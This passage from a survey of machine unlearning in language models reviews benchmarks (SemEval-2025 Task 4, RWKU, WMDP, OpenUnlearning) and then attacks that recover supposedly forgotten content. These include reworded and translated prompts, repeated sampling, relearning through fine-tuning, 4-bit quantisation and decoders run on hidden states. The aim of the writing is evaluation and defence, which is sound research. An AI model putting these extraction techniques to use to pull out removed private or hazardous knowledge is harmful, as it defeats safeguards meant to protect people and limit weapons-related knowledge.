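final score = (task aggregate + membership score + MMLU accuracy) / 3

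To keep out methods that wrecked the model, the organisers rejected any 7-billion-parameter entry whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, three quarters of the original model's. The leaders were:

| Team, 7-billion-parameter model | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
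| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.326 |

ZJUKLAB, which placed second, had the best task aggregate of the five teams and almost the worst membership score. Its final score is (0.944 + 0.048 + 0.471) / 3, or about 0.488, which the official table gives as 0.487. A membership score of 0.048 means that |AUC − 0.5| is (1 − 0.048) / 2, or 0.476, so the AUC was either 0.024 or 0.976, close to perfect separation. The team scored between 0.98 and 1 on the text tests for the forget set. A membership test could therefore still identify the forgotten biographies, even though the model's output suggested they were gone.

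The team's own report suggests that its model had forgotten too much. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe training one version that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merging them. On the competition's scale, which runs the opposite way from MUSE's, a low AUC means that the forgotten text is unusually unfamiliar to the model. In the team's local tests on the public documents, the two versions scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model scored 0.501, almost exactly the target. The organisers' run on the hidden documents gave a very different result, so the public documents alone would have been very misleading about the method. Xu and colleagues suspect that differences between the two datasets explain the gap.

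Their model had a further fault that the final score did not reflect. It had learned to answer some questions with strings of sixes, probably because the biographies contain so many digits. When Xu and colleagues asked it which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it answered with sixes. On 50 such general questions, it scored 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original model. Its MMLU accuracy had hardly changed, presumably because choosing among options is easier than writing an answer.

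The formula has weaknesses. The team SHA256 scored 0.711 with the larger model, more than the winner, although the MMLU accuracy of SHA256's model had dropped to 0.275. Guessing among four options would give about 0.25. Only the separate minimum for MMLU accuracy kept the team from first place. The competition also had no retrained model for comparison, so it treated an AUC of 0.5 as ideal. Xu and colleagues measured 0.46 on the published OLMo model, before the organisers' fine-tuning, which suggests that the two groups of biographies already differed slightly. MUSE avoids this problem by measuring a retrained model's AUC.

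The winning team, AILS-NTUA, did well on all three parts and also won with the smaller model. But its larger model's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.494 to 0.443. The organisers report that certain prompts made it produce garbage, and they conclude that the task remains unsolved.

### Real people and hazardous subjects

Most of what people want removed from a model is knowledge from pretraining, and two benchmarks test its removal directly. For *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people by the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. An unlearning method receives only the model and the name of the person to forget, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues consider this more realistic, since developers rarely know every document that mentions someone, and reusing sensitive documents for unlearning could leak them.

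Most unlearning methods need text to train on, so the researchers had the original model write descriptions of each person and used them as the forget set. With gradient ascent, the model forgot roughly as much from these descriptions as from Wikipedia text, but kept more of its knowledge about related subjects.

RWKU has 13,131 questions and prompts about the 200 people: 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in, 2,879 ordinary questions, and 6,984 that use rewording or other tactics to draw out an answer. Another 11,379 test related knowledge that the model should keep. If the target is Stephen King, for instance, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining* but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The benchmark leaves out any question about a target that Llama 3 8B answered incorrectly before unlearning.

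How much a model appears to have forgotten depends heavily on the form of the question. When Llama 3 8B was trained to reply that it did not know, its ROUGE-L score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on ordinary questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. NPO reduced these scores to 21.0 and 33.4, but also lowered the score for related knowledge from 90.7 to 72.6. Prompting the model to act as if it had forgotten the person gave the lowest overall score on Llama 3 8B, but had much less effect on a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini. Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well models follow instructions.

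RWKU has no reference model, so we can't tell from it how many questions about Stephen King a model would still guess correctly if it had been trained without text about him. Maini and colleagues also doubt that forgetting celebrities is a useful goal. They expect erasure requests to come mainly from people who appear in a few documents, and think these requests should be easier to satisfy without damaging the model. If they are right, a method that fails on Stephen King might still work for Nora. RWKU can't test this because its designers chose people whom many models already know well.

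WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge of subjects instead of people, using multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes 4,157 questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, but the revised text of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) gives the total as 3,668. Because a public list of questions about making weapons would itself be dangerous, the experts who wrote WMDP asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous step, lies close to it, or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any they considered sensitive.

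The aim is to lower accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, without lowering scores on general tests such as MMLU. The forget set consists of scientific papers and technical documents, not the questions themselves, so a method has to generalise from the documents to the questions. The predecessor of RMU in the paper's first version lowered the accuracy of Yi-34B, a 34-billion-parameter model, from 76.3% to 30.9% in biology and from 45.8% to 29.2% in computer security. It also lowered the model's MMLU accuracy from 72.9% to 69.0%.

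The team withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The models were about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy for the private ones, at least when testing with multiple-choice questions.

WMDP is less informative about practical danger. Its designers accept that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of a plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions to assess a new model, adds that these questions do not test whether the model would give harmful help in a conversation. WMDP also has no reference model trained without the hazardous material. Such a model might well score above the 25% target by reasoning from ordinary biology, so reaching the target may require more than removing hazardous knowledge.

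Developers still use WMDP to measure what new models know. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives accuracies of 78.1% to 86.4% for four models on the 1,273 biology questions, and 64.6% to 76.5% on the 408 chemistry questions. The benchmark's designers did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduces WMDP++, which extends the benchmark with boundary questions and with attempts to extract the removed content.

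### Comparing methods on equal terms

At first, the benchmarks were hard to use together. RMU had results only on WMDP, UNDIAL had none on TOFU, MUSE or WMDP, and researchers used one version of NPO for TOFU and another for MUSE. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) combined the three benchmarks in one software framework, *OpenUnlearning*, with nine unlearning methods and 16 measures. Anyone can now, for example, apply MUSE's privacy score to a model trained on TOFU. They also released more than 450 models for study.

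They used some of these models to test the measures themselves. They trained 30 models on TOFU's forget set in various forms and 30 on similar data without those facts, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the truth ratio scored 0.95, membership inference based on loss 0.93, and ROUGE 0.79.

A good measure should also give stable results. Dorna and colleagues compressed unlearned models by storing their parameters less precisely. Compression cannot add knowledge, so if the forgotten content seems to return, the earlier result was wrong. They also retrained the models on the forgotten facts to see whether the score recovered faster than in a model that had never been trained on them. Membership inference scored only 0.48 out of 1 on the compression test, and the truth ratio scored only 0.43 on the retraining test.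 The best measure overall was extraction strength, which reflects how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly.

Their comparison of eight methods on TOFU shows how much the choice of average affects a ranking. They scored each method for forgetting, privacy and utility and took the harmonic mean. The last column of the next table gives the ordinary average of the same scores, which is how the SemEval competition combined its scores.

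| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.59 |

SimNPO comes first in both rankings, but gradient difference moves from last of the eight methods to second. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking procedures give very different results. In the first column, the best forgetting score is one close to the reference model's 0.31, which is low because that model can still match parts of some answers. SimNPO's 0.32 is almost exactly right. A method that scores 0.97 has gone far beyond the reference model, which lowers its privacy score.

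### Newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks mostly address particular gaps in the older ones. The questions in *ShadowBench* (2026) describe a person without giving the name. After unlearning with three common methods, Qwen3-8B still answered 58% to 69% of these questions correctly, down from 100%. Llama 3 8B fell further, to between 35% and 40%, but its accuracy on a test of other knowledge also fell, from 100% to about half or less. *ShadowBench* would matter to Nora, because a stranger could ask for the number of the violin repairer in Duluth.

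*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses linked facts from encyclopedias, because a model may be able to infer a removed fact from others it still knows. PISTOL builds similar links between invented people and organisations. According to *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, DUAL distinguishes knowledge learned in pretraining from knowledge learned in later fine-tuning, DUSK covers facts in both the forget set and the retain set, PCH covers requests that affect one another, and ORT varies how the questions express a fact.

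The five main benchmarks compare as follows.

| Benchmark | Content to forget | Where the model learned it | Main scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning | Forget quality, model utility | Pretraining knowledge, and requests to forget one fact about a person |
| MUSE | BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | Repetition, knowledge, PrivLeak, answers about the retain set | General abilities, and traces in the model's activations |
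| SemEval-2025 Task 4 (LUME) | Invented stories, invented private details, Wikipedia biographies | Fine-tuning, and pretraining for the Wikipedia biographies | Average of task aggregate, membership score and MMLU | A reference model |
| RWKU | 200 famous people | Pretraining | ROUGE-L on three forms of question, and on related knowledge | A reference model, and people who appear in few documents |
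| WMDP | Hazardous biology, computer security and chemistry | Pretraining | Multiple-choice accuracy, with 25% as the target | A reference model, written answers and multistep tasks |

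## Can removed text and facts be recovered?

A good benchmark score shows that a model did not give the content it was meant to forget when asked the benchmark's questions. In a recovery test, someone tries harder to extract that content. Some tests use only questions, so any chatbot user could attempt them. Others change the model or read its internal activity, which requires access to its parameters. In both cases, a recovered answer is evidence of leftover knowledge only if a model that never saw the content would be less likely to give it.

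### Reworded questions

Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared six unlearning methods, then ran recovery tests. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO did very well on forget quality, TOFU's standard measure, scoring between 0.919 and 0.999 whether the model had to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. RMU scored between 0.466 and 0.765. The two prompt-based methods did so badly on the larger forget sets that the researchers left them out of the recovery tests.

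The tests used the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and Nikolai Abilov. A second language model reworded each question in eight ways and revised the attempts that failed. A third model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The table shows the share of attempts that leaked for four of the eight types of rewording, and the average for all eight.

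| Form of question | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Text to complete | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of all eight | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The untouched model leaked in 87.5% of attempts, so even the best method seems to have lowered the rate by only 15 percentage points. Microsoft's post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), is headlined "AI models told to forget can still be made to remember". The headline is true of some answers, but the leak rate is much less certain.

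The first reason for doubt is that about 80% of the direct questions were judged to leak the fact, though they ask for it in nearly plain words. Disguised wording therefore can't explain most of the leakage. The models may never have stopped giving the answers. Forget quality could have missed this because it does not measure what a model writes, and with only 40 questions it can miss a large difference between two models. Alternatively, the judge may have counted answers as leaks when they revealed nothing.

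There is some evidence for both explanations. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the SimNPO model said that Basil's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The correct answer is a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the false one a score of 0.739. The false sentence shares eleven of the correct sentence's fourteen words, in the same order. In the second, the RMU model wrongly described Abilov as an author of programming books, and the judge's score of 0.213 just passed the threshold. In the third, the judge rejected a correct answer, giving it a score of 0.190.

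Gupta and colleagues chose the ten cases by hand, so the audit can't give an error rate. They also report a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L across all 1,280 answers. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because ROUGE-L measures shared words and would also give the florist answer a high score.

Some of the leaks are unmistakable. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how the professions of Abilov's parents shaped his writing. Other leaks could be guesses. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which could be guessed from his surname, meaning "the Kuwaiti". Another answer counted as a leak was that he is male.

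Testing a model never trained on the two authors would show how many answers can be guessed. Gupta and colleagues needed such a model to calculate forget quality, but they did not run the recovery tests on it. They compare the methods only with an "unprotected base model", which they don't define but which is presumably the model trained on all the authors, before unlearning. If a never-trained model leaked in 10% of attempts under the same judge, the four methods would have removed very little, but if it leaked in 70%, NPO's 72.8% would mean almost everything had been removed. The study therefore shows that some forgotten text can be recovered, but not how much.

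### Translated questions

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. They rejected one poor translation and asked all four models the other 279 questions. Of the 1,116 answers, 33 (2.95%) leaked. German had the highest rate, at 10% for every method. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks.

This does not show that forgotten facts are safer in other languages. The translated questions were asked without the rewording and retries, and leaks were measured differently, with an answer counted as leaked if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. The paper does not say whether the researchers also translated the correct answers. If they compared replies in Arabic or Japanese with English sentences, even a correct reply would have shared almost no words with the reference, which could explain the absence of leaks in those languages.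 The identical German rates for four different methods also suggest that the measure reflected something about the questions, such as names, more than differences in forgetting.

Gupta and colleagues did not test the original model on the translated questions, so it is unclear whether their test could detect a leak at all. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that did recover forgotten information from models through translation.

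### Repeated sampling

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Most benchmarks turn this off and take the most probable token every time. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what happens when someone keeps asking. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If each answer has an independent chance p of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

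1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 1%, this is 1% for a single answer and about 72% for 128 answers.

They drew 200 answers to each TOFU question from several versions of a small Llama model and used another model to check whether each answer implied the correct one. They also tested a reference model trained without data about the forgotten authors, a comparison Gupta and colleagues did not make.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
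|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The reference model reached 62.2% without having seen the authors, presumably because 128 guesses at something like a novelist's genre will often include the right one. NPO's 74.5% therefore doesn't show on its own that unlearning failed. The same thing happened with a BBC news question about which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The correct answer, 669, appeared among 64 answers from a model unlearned with NPO and among 64 from a model retrained without the article.

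A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the original model and the reference model a method closes. NPO closes about 69% of the gap when one answer is sampled and 53% when 128 are. Repeated sampling therefore reveals leftover knowledge that a single answer misses, though much less than the raw scores suggest. RULE, the researchers' own method, scores far below the reference model, so it apparently suppresses lucky guesses as well as memorized answers.

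The test is more informative for facts that are hard to guess. A reference model that produces Nora's number by chance once in 10,000 answers would produce it at least once in a set of 128 answers only about 1.3% of the time. If an unlearned model produced it in half of such sets, it would almost certainly still contain the number.

Leakage also depends on how the software picks tokens. When Reisizadeh and colleagues limited the choice to the few most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU barely rose as the model generated more answers. A company can set this limit on its own chatbot, but not on an open-weight model that other people run.

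### Inference from related facts

Users may also be able to work out a removed fact from others that the model still gives. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* with 200 real facts that each of two models had learned. After unlearning, they asked the model about facts up to three links away from the removed one and kept the statements it affirmed with enough confidence. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated, from 0 to 5, how strongly those statements supported the removed fact.

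One removed fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model became unsure of this, but it still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer from these two statements that the removed fact was likely, but not certain.

Wei and colleagues measured effectiveness as the relative fall in the rating:

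effectiveness = (rating before − rating after) / rating before

In one test of NPO on Qwen2.5-7B, effectiveness was 0.389 when the test covered only the removed fact and 0.244 when it also covered related facts. Including related facts lowered effectiveness by at least 20% in most combinations of model, method and training format. Some of these percentages mean little. One method's effectiveness fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, so it had hardly removed anything to begin with. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since its ratings of 50 cases correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

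Preventing such inferences is a broader aim than removal. A model trained without the fact of who created Brookfield Place could still reach the same conclusion from the other two facts, so by the reference standard nothing has leaked. The inference would still matter to a person who wants nobody to learn the fact from the model. Nora's birthplace might be inferred in this way, but no set of facts about her shop implies the last four digits of her phone number.

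### Further training

Relearning is the return of forgotten content after a small amount of further training. The simplest test trains the unlearned model on some of the forgotten content and measures how much comes back. However, this training may teach the content again. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained unlearned models for 75 steps on part of MUSE's news forget set. The SimNPO model's score for repeating articles rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The original model scored only 56.3 before unlearning, so the training evidently did more than recover text that unlearning had hidden.

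One way round this is to compare how fast the unlearned model relearns the content with how fast a model that never saw it learns it. Dorna and colleagues used this comparison to test their measures. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training quickly regained the answers about the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. A newer method slowed the relearning but did not match retraining without those answers.

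Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a better solution, which was to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on others:

1. Choose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain it on four fifths of them, or 628 questions.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, or 157 questions.

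Suppose the model has unlearned that the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, and a tester retrains it on the year of the first Moon landing and hundreds of other dates, none of which gives any information about the WHO. If the parameters no longer hold the WHO's founding year, the model can still only guess it. But if unlearning merely taught the model to avoid questions about dates, retraining on the other dates can undo the avoidance, so that the model answers 1948 again.

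Deeb and Roger use a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's original parameters and U(θ) its parameters after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, if the WHO had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned parameters would be no different, apart from the random variation in training. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

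They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on other knowledge by no more than 5%, then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, so the unlearned model would have regained roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. That would still mean that most of the knowledge had remained in the model after unlearning. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge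 to 25%, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material.

As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never learned these birth years, trained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above guessing, so learning some of the birth years did not teach it the others. They had no such control for real events, because any model they could use had already been trained on text about them. For those facts, the argument depends on how unrelated the questions are.

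The birthdays also gave the best results for unlearning. Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks that teach their content by fine-tuning, such as TOFU and MUSE, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for Nora's page, which was in the pretraining data. But the birthdays were the only fine-tuned dataset in the study.

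Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different way, so a low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they remain.

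Forgotten content can also come back by accident, when a developer fine-tunes an unlearned model for some other purpose. Yoon, Hong and colleagues investigated which harmless text is most likely to cause this. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then retrained it either on other facts about those authors, such as where they were born, or on questions that asked for the full names of authors it was supposed to remember. They then asked the model for the forgotten authors' full names.

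The questions about other authors' names were much more effective. In one test of gradient ascent, a few steps of training on them restored forgotten names, while training on facts about the forgotten authors restored none, even though those facts included the names. A shared sentence form seems to have mattered more than a shared subject. A full name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti would be very hard to guess, so the model had probably kept these names.

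Earlier research suggested that relearning depended mainly on the subject of the fine-tuning text. Yoon and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with the same number of training steps for each kind of text, and most of the difference disappeared. Meaningless filler text brought back answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as a description of Harry Potter did. Fine-tuning on a list of other shops' phone numbers might therefore bring back Nora's.

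### Lower numerical precision

Quantisation, the kind of compression that Dorna and colleagues used, stores each parameter with fewer bits. People often quantise open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation can undo unlearning without special questions or further training.

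The reason is rounding. In the version they describe, each parameter w becomes the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = largest absolute value of any parameter / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where N is the number of bits. If the largest value is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a parameter from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. With 8 bits they become 29.7 and 32.8, and most of the change survives. Developers keep the changes small in order to protect the model's other knowledge, so 4-bit rounding can turn the unlearned model back into something close to the original.

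The next table shows how closely several models repeated MUSE's forgotten texts before and after 4-bit rounding. Higher scores mean more repetition.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Harry Potter, full precision | Harry Potter, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Reference | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
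| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |

Across the unlearning methods with a retain term, models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed little. Models trained with plain gradient ascent still scored zero at 4 bits, but only because the training had destroyed them.

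Rounding brought forgotten texts back in the unlearned models but made the reference model repeat them slightly less. The texts that returned must therefore have been left over from the original training, which is some of the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave text in the parameters.

With some newer methods, rounding a model's parameters restores less of the removed content. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting largely survives 4-bit rounding, with some loss of usefulness. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for repeating news from 1.1 to 5.8 but did not raise the score for books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery, after disturbing only about 0.1% of the parameters.

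### Traces in hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can also hold a fact in its hidden states, or activations, without ever outputting it. The last step of a language model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two possible tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 5 and 4. So if a fact shifts the hidden state only in a direction that raises every score equally, the fact is inside the model but doesn't affect its answers.

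The proof shows that this can happen, not that unlearning methods cause it. To look for hidden facts in practice, the researchers took models unlearned on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP and trained a small decoder for each layer. They trained each decoder on 80% of the forget-set questions to write the answers from that layer's hidden states, then tested it on the other 20%.

On TOFU, nearly all the methods leaked more from the model's hidden states than from its answers. One MUSE question is about the year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 and one unlearned with SimNPO answered 2000, but the decoders read 2005 from a late layer of both. RMU had done well in an earlier test that used simpler decoders to choose among fixed options, but on WMDP's biology questions the new decoders recovered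 more from the model unlearned with RMU than from those unlearned with NPO or SimNPO.

The design resembles Deeb and Roger's, but the evidence is weaker because the questions are not independent. TOFU has twenty questions about each author, and the answers overlap. If the split put questions about the same author on both sides, as seems likely, a decoder could have learned an author's genre from one answer and repeated it in another. Training decoders on a reference model would show how often this happens, but the researchers did not do this.

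## What does removal cost the rest of the model?

A ruined model can pass every recovery test, so the harder task is to remove the target content while keeping related knowledge. For example, removing Nora's phone number should not remove her birthplace or the numbers of other shops. Unintended losses like these are called collateral damage. Boundary knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close in subject to the removed content, is most at risk.

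### Why related knowledge suffers

The arithmetic of a single layer explains much of the problem. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a grid of parameters W. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, build on a standard result: one training step on one example changes the grid by

ΔW = −η δ xᵀ

where η is the step size and δ describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. The same step changes the layer's response to any other input z by

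ΔW z = −η δ (x · z)

The dot product x · z multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose the model is to forget a passage about anthrax that gives x = (3, 1). The passage's dot product with itself is 10. A question about vaccines that gives (2, 1) has a dot product of 7 with the passage, so its output moves 70% as far as the passage's. A question about opera that gives (−1, 3) has a dot product of zero, so its output does not move. Real inputs have thousands of entries and pass through many layers, but texts on related subjects tend to produce similar activations.

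Measurements fit this account. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples lost more when their activations were closer to those of the forget set. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found a related pattern within the forget set. Facts with many strong connections to others were the easiest to recall before unlearning but the least likely to survive gradient ascent with a KL penalty, although the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25).

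*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* directly tests whether shared structure increases the damage to other knowledge. The researchers trained six small models on Wikipedia and varied how much structure biology shared with other subjects. They reduced the sharing by letting biology articles change only a small reserved part of the network for part of the training. They then made every model forget biology to the same degree. The best-separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under RMU and a form of gradient ascent, and about three quarters as much under another method. The special training may have changed more than the shared structure, but the data and unlearning methods stayed the same.

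### What a general test misses

Developers usually check for collateral damage with a broad test such as MMLU. If a model's accuracy fell from 60% to 25%, the level of random guessing, in three of MMLU's 57 subjects and stayed the same in the rest, its average would drop by less than two points, assuming each subject had the same number of questions.

WMDP++, which Diamant and colleagues released in August 2026, adds two measurements to the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge. The first is accuracy on safe boundary questions. GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous questions in biology and computer security into 25 categories per field, then wrote four safe questions per category, or 100 per field. The second is a worst-case recovery score, which is the highest accuracy on the hazardous questions that any of three kinds of recovery attempt reached. One kind used the model's parameters, and the other two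 used only conversation.

They tested five methods on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr 7B: RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad. ELM trains a model to avoid words that signal expertise in the subject, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting step that conflicts with the retain set. The next table gives the biology results for Llama 3 8B. All the questions have four options.

| Method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, worst-case recovery | MMLU | MMLU biology | Safe boundary questions |
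|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | – | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 66% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 54% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 42% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 62% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good on direct questions, but the recovery attempts raised SimNPO's accuracy to 60%, not far below the original 69%, and RMU's to only 28%.

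The model treated with RMU had also lost safe biology knowledge. It did no better than guessing on the safe questions, and its general score had fallen by a third. A model that can't answer biology questions at all will still fail the hazardous ones after attempts to recover that knowledge, so its low recovery score is poor evidence of precise removal. A more extreme case comes from computer security, where a Llama model treated with RMU had the lowest recovery score in the study, 26.6%, but scored only 23% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing.

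A method can damage the rest of the model without thoroughly removing the target content. SimNPO damaged boundary knowledge almost as much as RMU did but gave little protection. Recovering the answers depended on access to the parameters. In biology, the two attempts to recover them through conversation left all five Llama models scoring close to 25%, so a company that keeps its parameters private would face less risk.

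Zephyr is the clearest example of damage that a general test barely detects. With RMU, its MMLU score fell from 59% to 58% and its score on MMLU's biology questions fell from 72% to 69%, but its boundary score fell from 98% to 47%.

Zephyr treated with ELM still had some of the boundary knowledge it seemed to have lost. It scored 28% on the safe biology questions, but 93% when the prompt began with other safe questions and their answers. The same kind of prompt raised its accuracy on hazardous questions from 27% to 47%, so ELM had apparently suppressed both kinds of knowledge. Most of the other models did worse with examples in the prompt. Zephyr treated with SimNPO fell from 67%, the best boundary score in biology without examples, to exactly 25%, which is what a model would score by always picking the same letter if the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters.

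The results on the boundary questions call for some caution. A human expert checked the computer security questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The original Llama's perfect score is also odd. Llama gets 75% on MMLU biology, and a model with that chance of answering each question correctly would get all 100 right about three times in ten trillion attempts. Choosing questions that the model could already answer would explain the score, but Diamant and colleagues do not report doing this. The questions may be easier than the intended expert level, or their wording may give the answers away. Neither would explain a fall to 26%, but the scores may overstate how much expert knowledge the models had to lose. With 100 questions, the margin of error is also about nine points, so RMU's 26% and SimNPO's 29% are effectively the same. Both models are also small by current standards.

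### How far the damage spreads

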